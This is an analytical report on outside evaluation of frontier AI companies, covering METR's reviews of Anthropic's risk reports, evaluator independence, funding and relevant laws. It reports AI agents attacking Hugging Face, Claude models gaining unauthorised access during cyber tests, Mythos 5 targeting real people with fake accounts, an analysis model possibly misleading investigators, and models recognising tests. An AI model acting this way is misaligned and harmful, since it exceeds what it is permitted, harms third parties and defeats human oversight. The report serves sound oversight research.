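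The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outsiders hired to confirm the developer's dangerous-capability tests for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Anthropic has come closest, through METR's reviews of its risk reports. In March, METR (2026) had access to the unredacted text when it reviewed the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. Anthropic's terms also allowed METR to publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) published its view that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

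### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. They can study a model during training and check whether the company's monitoring works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts support the argument. About 95% of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no test before a public release would have covered that model.

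In METR's first embedded exercise, one staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, and METR published an account of it on March 26, 2026.

METR was also running a wider pilot at the time, though from outside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. They could also leave the pilot without a public announcement at any point before they approved the use of that information.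 All four stayed, but a fifth company could have joined and left without the public knowing.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates to be covered, and the investigation was limited to seven questions. It left out the questions that arguably matter most for preventing another attack: how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

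The investigators could interview OpenAI's researchers, and spoke to nine in some depth. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also shut off from its own researchers, and they had to request data instead of searching for it themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of that set in its drafts. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and had supplied about 1,300 transcripts by the last visit. The wider search made the report much better, but a less cooperative company could have stopped after the first two days.

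OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad terms of the engagement. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The public version was still 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR didn't see OpenAI's account before publication and didn't check its claims.

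Three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that Sol's analysis often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and couldn't rule out that it had misled the team. Even an evaluator that is independent of a company can depend on that company's model in this way. It would at least have been useful to have another developer's model analyse the transcripts as well.

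METR now wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants these outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators could run Sol but not the main model, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

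### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Within a week, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and publish their methods and the terms of their access. They also ask that AI companies not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. They want each company to take in several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

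Access is useful only if evaluators know what they are looking for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. An evaluator with staff-level access could check a claim such as "our monitoring covers every internal use of this model" in a few weeks. Evaluators who are only invited to look around could easily write a favorable report with little substance.

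Anthropic announced its arrangement on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

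Anthropic's own standard for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it. Accenture probably meets that standard, since it is far too large to depend on one AI developer. It is less likely to meet the open letter's standard, because Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The agreements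 can fulfill the accord and still fall short of Altman's promise, because the accord requires less. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the next phase will show whether Altman's pledge still stands.

### What the law requires

American state laws mostly require developers to disclose outside testing rather than to have it done. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require large developers, by the time they deploy a new frontier model, to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so, but the rule still has some value because publishing that would be awkward.

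From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't tie the payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers whether the developer followed the law's requirements for its safety framework, so an auditor could, without testing a model, approve a developer that had faithfully carried out a weak plan.

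The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their most advanced models and give them adequate access, information, time and computing power. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. The longest periods that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported for their 2026 models were at least a week shorter.

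That doesn't prove a breach, because the Code has exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if it has already shown a comparable model to be safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a great deal because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, few organisations can do this work. Signing the Code is also voluntary, as is joining the US government's classified testing framework.

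### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. It told the Future of Life Institute that CAISI, UK AISI and METR have no financial ties to it. It listed Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties, which suggests that they accept payment. Google DeepMind pays evaluators for their time. Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. Anthropic's and Meta's arrangements for their 2026 flagship models are not public.

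Banning fees that depend on an evaluation's results removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves evaluators tempted to soften a report to win the next contract. Unlike an evaluator with ten clients, one with two probably can't afford to lose either, and outside observers can rarely tell how much an evaluator depends on each client.

METR refuses payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the models. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days. OpenAI doesn't regard credits as a financial incentive, because evaluators mainly spend them on the evaluation. That seems right about motive, since METR can't pay salaries with credits. But evaluators still depend on them in practice, because few nonprofits could cover such a bill for every investigation.

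Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, so neither needs AI companies' money. Both still need a company's consent to test its unreleased models, and a government may have its own reasons to stay on good terms with a large AI company.

Charitable money, the other main source, also comes with ties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for ABC-Bench, the biology test that Anthropic and OpenAI have both used. The fund's main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also led an early investment round in Anthropic. He has long been associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has supported work on AI risk for many years. These ties don't show that a donor influenced a test. But the ICML funding study found that many evaluators share a small circle of funders. Part of that circle has also had a stake in a company under evaluation.

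### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

Days after Amodei's pledge, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would struggle to meet that standard. People also move between companies and evaluators. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI.

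METR is unusually frank about how this affects its work. In the pilot with four companies, it challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. A reader commenting on the pilot report pointed out that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff were conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

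The best reply to doubts about METR's independence is its record of unwelcome findings, such as its May verdict on Anthropic's risk report. A group that cared mainly about staying on good terms with the companies would have softened its criticism. It is also hard to see who could replace METR at short notice. Accountants are numerous enough to keep their distance from clients, but most people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do so in or near the companies that build them.

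The staffing criticism is harder to answer. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to test it directly, partly because it lacked capacity. Three people investigated an attack that involved about 700 AI agents, and six are now examining one of the world's largest AI developers. If every developer kept its promise to embed evaluators, the few groups that several companies already use would have to grow quickly or do each job less thoroughly. They would probably hire from the companies, which would make the first problem worse.

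Gyges's third point is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. Anthropic could end METR's access tomorrow and lose only some reputation. The open letter's proposal for several evaluators in each company would make ending access more embarrassing and make any one group's friendships matter less. Only a legal right of access would prevent a company from removing its evaluators, and none of the three state laws gives evaluators a standing right to work inside a developer.

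## Do outside evaluations correct developers' claims, and do developers act on them?

Outside evaluators have corrected several of developers' claims about their own models. They have usually disputed a company's reasoning or confidence rather than its main conclusion. It is harder to tell whether developers act on these findings, because for most of the serious problems on record, no company has publicly described a specific fix and credited the outside finding.

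### 25 documented responses to 179 findings

The main evidence on how companies respond to outside evaluations comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

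| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific company response | 154 |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 |

An adverse finding had to rest on test results or other data and point to a possible hazard that developers' public safety frameworks recognise. This standard is fair because companies can hardly call a danger irrelevant when the industry's own safety plans list it.

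Under the researchers' stricter definition, a company had responded only if it publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the problem, and the company had to link it explicitly to the outside finding. Companies did all this for 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings (14%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

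The main limit is that private or unattributed fixes don't count. Suppose an institute tells a company about a jailbreak, the company blocks it within a week, and the next system card mentions "improved safeguards" without naming the institute. The finding would still count among the 154. The share of findings that companies ignored could be far below 86%. Casper and his co-authors conclude only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited.

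Companies sometimes have good reasons to say little about a fix, because describing it can show attackers where to look. Some of the reports probably also concern open-weight models, and a developer can't patch copies that other people have downloaded. It would help to know how often companies publicly document fixes for problems their own staff found. If that share were also about 14%, it would show that companies are secretive about fixes in general, not that they neglect outsiders.

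Even on the most generous reading, outsiders can't check whether most of these problems still exist. The researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal rules for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. A modest version would give a company 60 days to label each serious finding as fixed, disputed or accepted, then let the evaluator rerun the test. The company wouldn't have to reveal how the fix works.

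### When METR and Anthropic answer the same question

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports allow a closer comparison than any count, because both organisations judge the same models. The reviews began with a 2025 pilot on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed that the redactions were justified. It also acknowledged that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

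The clearest confirmation came in early 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging work in a way that led to catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although METR thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version after getting answers to more than two dozen questions. METR mostly checked Anthropic's argument and evidence, which is weaker confirmation than repeating the tests. CAISI repeated tests and reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark scores for GLM-5.2, but those scores measured ordinary ability.

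By August 2026, METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but they agreed much less on the reasons. Anthropic had rated the risk very low in February. The company's argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills to cause harm without people noticing. Anthropic also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misbehaviour.

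In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

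This disagreement matters more than the shared rating. If the risk is low because models aren't yet capable enough, the conclusion will stop being true as they improve, whereas well-tested safeguards might keep the risk low for several more releases.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The veto power may still have made the reviewers more cautious, but how critical their review was suggests that the effect was small.

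### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

METR and Anthropic have disagreed most about how much AI is speeding up AI research. In May 2026, METR objected to the survey of Anthropic staff behind the company's February conclusion, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Anthropic responded by giving METR more evidence in a private supplement, which included the company's internal review of the report, some monitoring results and the survey questions. METR (2026) then issued an updated review.

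The August report set off a sharper dispute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI's boost to its research as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said it had plausibly exceeded a factor of two overall.

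In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

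METR published its own measurement on the same day, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It then compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

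| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public statement, August | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private central estimate, August | Just below 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate from the benchmark index, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

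METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The measurements also mostly cover tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so they are weaker evidence about messier work.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and Anthropic's public statement may well have been correct. But the statement made the question sound settled, while the private report treated it as open.

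A METR researcher reached a higher figure from public data. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to that figure and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which some of Kwa's colleagues dispute. Doubling researchers' output also wouldn't double the pace of progress if computing power were holding them back.

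### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. By contrast, the four companies in METR's early 2026 report had redacted almost nothing important.

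Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable. A detailed account of how a leading company got faster would be valuable to its competitors, and helping them speed up could increase the risk. But because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

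METR had unusual access, but the public got little of the evidence. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes this problem well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, whoever makes them. Cotra also notes that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. Anthropic's factor-of-two claim comes closer than most, which is partly why METR could challenge it.

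Anthropic changed its public position within a week, stating in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. METR's findings may have influenced the filing, though the company cited its expectations of future models. Either way, the change wouldn't count as a response under the Belfer definition, because admitting to having met a threshold isn't a mitigation.

### A correction before the outsiders had read anything

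In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff compiling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

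Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then notified everyone affected and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

Anthropic corrected its own record because it was preparing to show its work to an outside reviewer. METR had not tested a model or made any criticism. This benefit of outside review is easy to miss, and the Belfer count would probably omit it because Anthropic's staff found the mistake. The correction also depended on Anthropic publicly disclosing a mistake that outsiders might never have noticed.

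On October 23, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had targeted real people in the institute's cybertesting incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts that the model took unsanctioned actions. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about why newer models did better. If the cause was improved training, Anthropic has largely fixed the problem, but if those models recognised the test, nobody knows whether it has.

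### Does self-testing bias the results?

In the disputes above, METR usually saw more risk or more uncertainty than Anthropic had reported. This may be because companies go easy on themselves, but reviewers also look for weak arguments and would tend to find some even in an honest report. Nearly all the cases come from Anthropic, which shows outsiders more of its reasoning than most companies do, and a company that published less would give reviewers fewer mistakes to find.

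The best evidence of bias is the difference between Anthropic's two versions of the August report. Both used the same data, but the public version was more definite and more reassuring. This suggests that bias, if there is any, may enter when a company decides what to tell the public rather than when it scores a test. Shortening a long, technical passage could also have caused this difference by accident.

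Proving that developers systematically understate hazards would require a planned comparison. Several developers would first list every hazard test they had run, including unpublished ones. Outsiders would then repeat a random sample of those tests on the same model versions, with equal tools and computing budgets and without knowing the developers' scores. Honest errors should be about equally likely to overstate or understate the danger, so outsiders would find a more dangerous result in at least 15 of 20 tests only about 2% of the time by chance. Repeating only published tests wouldn't be enough, because a developer can score every test fairly and still leave out the worst results.

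Equal budgets matter because insiders may well find more than outsiders. No outside group could have searched 481 million of Anthropic's transcripts. Evaluators with limited access also have trouble with models that can tell a test from real use, which is why Apollo Research (2026) wants access to models' internal workings. If an outsider finds less danger than the developer did, the developer may have been scrupulous, or the outsider may have had worse tools. Weaker tools could also hide a real bias in the developer's results.

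Companies also do not always want low scores on hazard tests. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers benefit from somewhat frightening results, since a model that could hack a bank also sounds like an impressive product. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that evaluations serve as marketing tools, governance tools and evidence for or against regulation. A company might therefore want its model to look powerful but safe enough to release. It would then report high scores and draw reassuring conclusions from them, a pattern much like the one Zach Stein-Perlman complained about in 2025.

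### Do outside evaluators give companies cover?

Some critics think outside evaluations do more harm than good. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the Torchbearer Community, argues that even a perfectly reliable warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation would stop a model because of a test result. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms. Alfour thinks people may take evaluators' silence as a sign that nothing is urgently wrong.

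Alfour's deeper objection is that companies should have to prove their models are safe. If a company may release a model unless an outsider shows that it is dangerous, the burden of proof falls on the public instead. Experts disagree widely about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Alfour thinks that disagreement should be enough to stop its development. Testing doesn't shift the burden to companies, because an evaluator can show that a model is dangerous but can't certify that it is safe. UK AISI says its own tests have this limit.

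Others make similar criticisms of Anthropic's arrangements. Gyges writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check on the company looks like an attempt to evade oversight, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The industry's own descriptions of outside evaluations give the critics some support, because they lean towards confirming what the company has already said. OpenAI describes the evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says they may "confirm or build confidence in safety claims".

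The best reply is that getting rid of evaluators wouldn't make companies prove their models are safe. Developers would still release models by default, with only their own tests to go on. A law requiring that proof would need people who could check it, and requiring companies to work with existing evaluators is much easier than building a profession after the law passes. Illinois's audits, due from 2028, will depend on such people. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both mistakes, because flawed evidence can still be useful.

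METR's critical reviews also show that an evaluator can refuse to lend developers credibility. But Alfour is right that such reviews automatically lead to little action, and the Belfer count, which found only one binding action, strongly supports this. The claim that evaluations have crowded out tougher laws is much harder to test. Alfour advises ControlAI, a campaign group that wants those laws, and so has a stake in where the money and attention go.

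Leicht worries that each time a company releases a model after an alarming result and nothing bad happens, the next alarm becomes easier to dismiss. Leicht proposes that evaluations lead to a plain recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and state whether a result concerns the current model or the direction of progress. METR already says whether it agrees with a company's risk rating, but a recommendation on release would be riskier for an evaluator that needs the company's cooperation. It might be better for a government body to combine several evaluators' results and make the recommendation.
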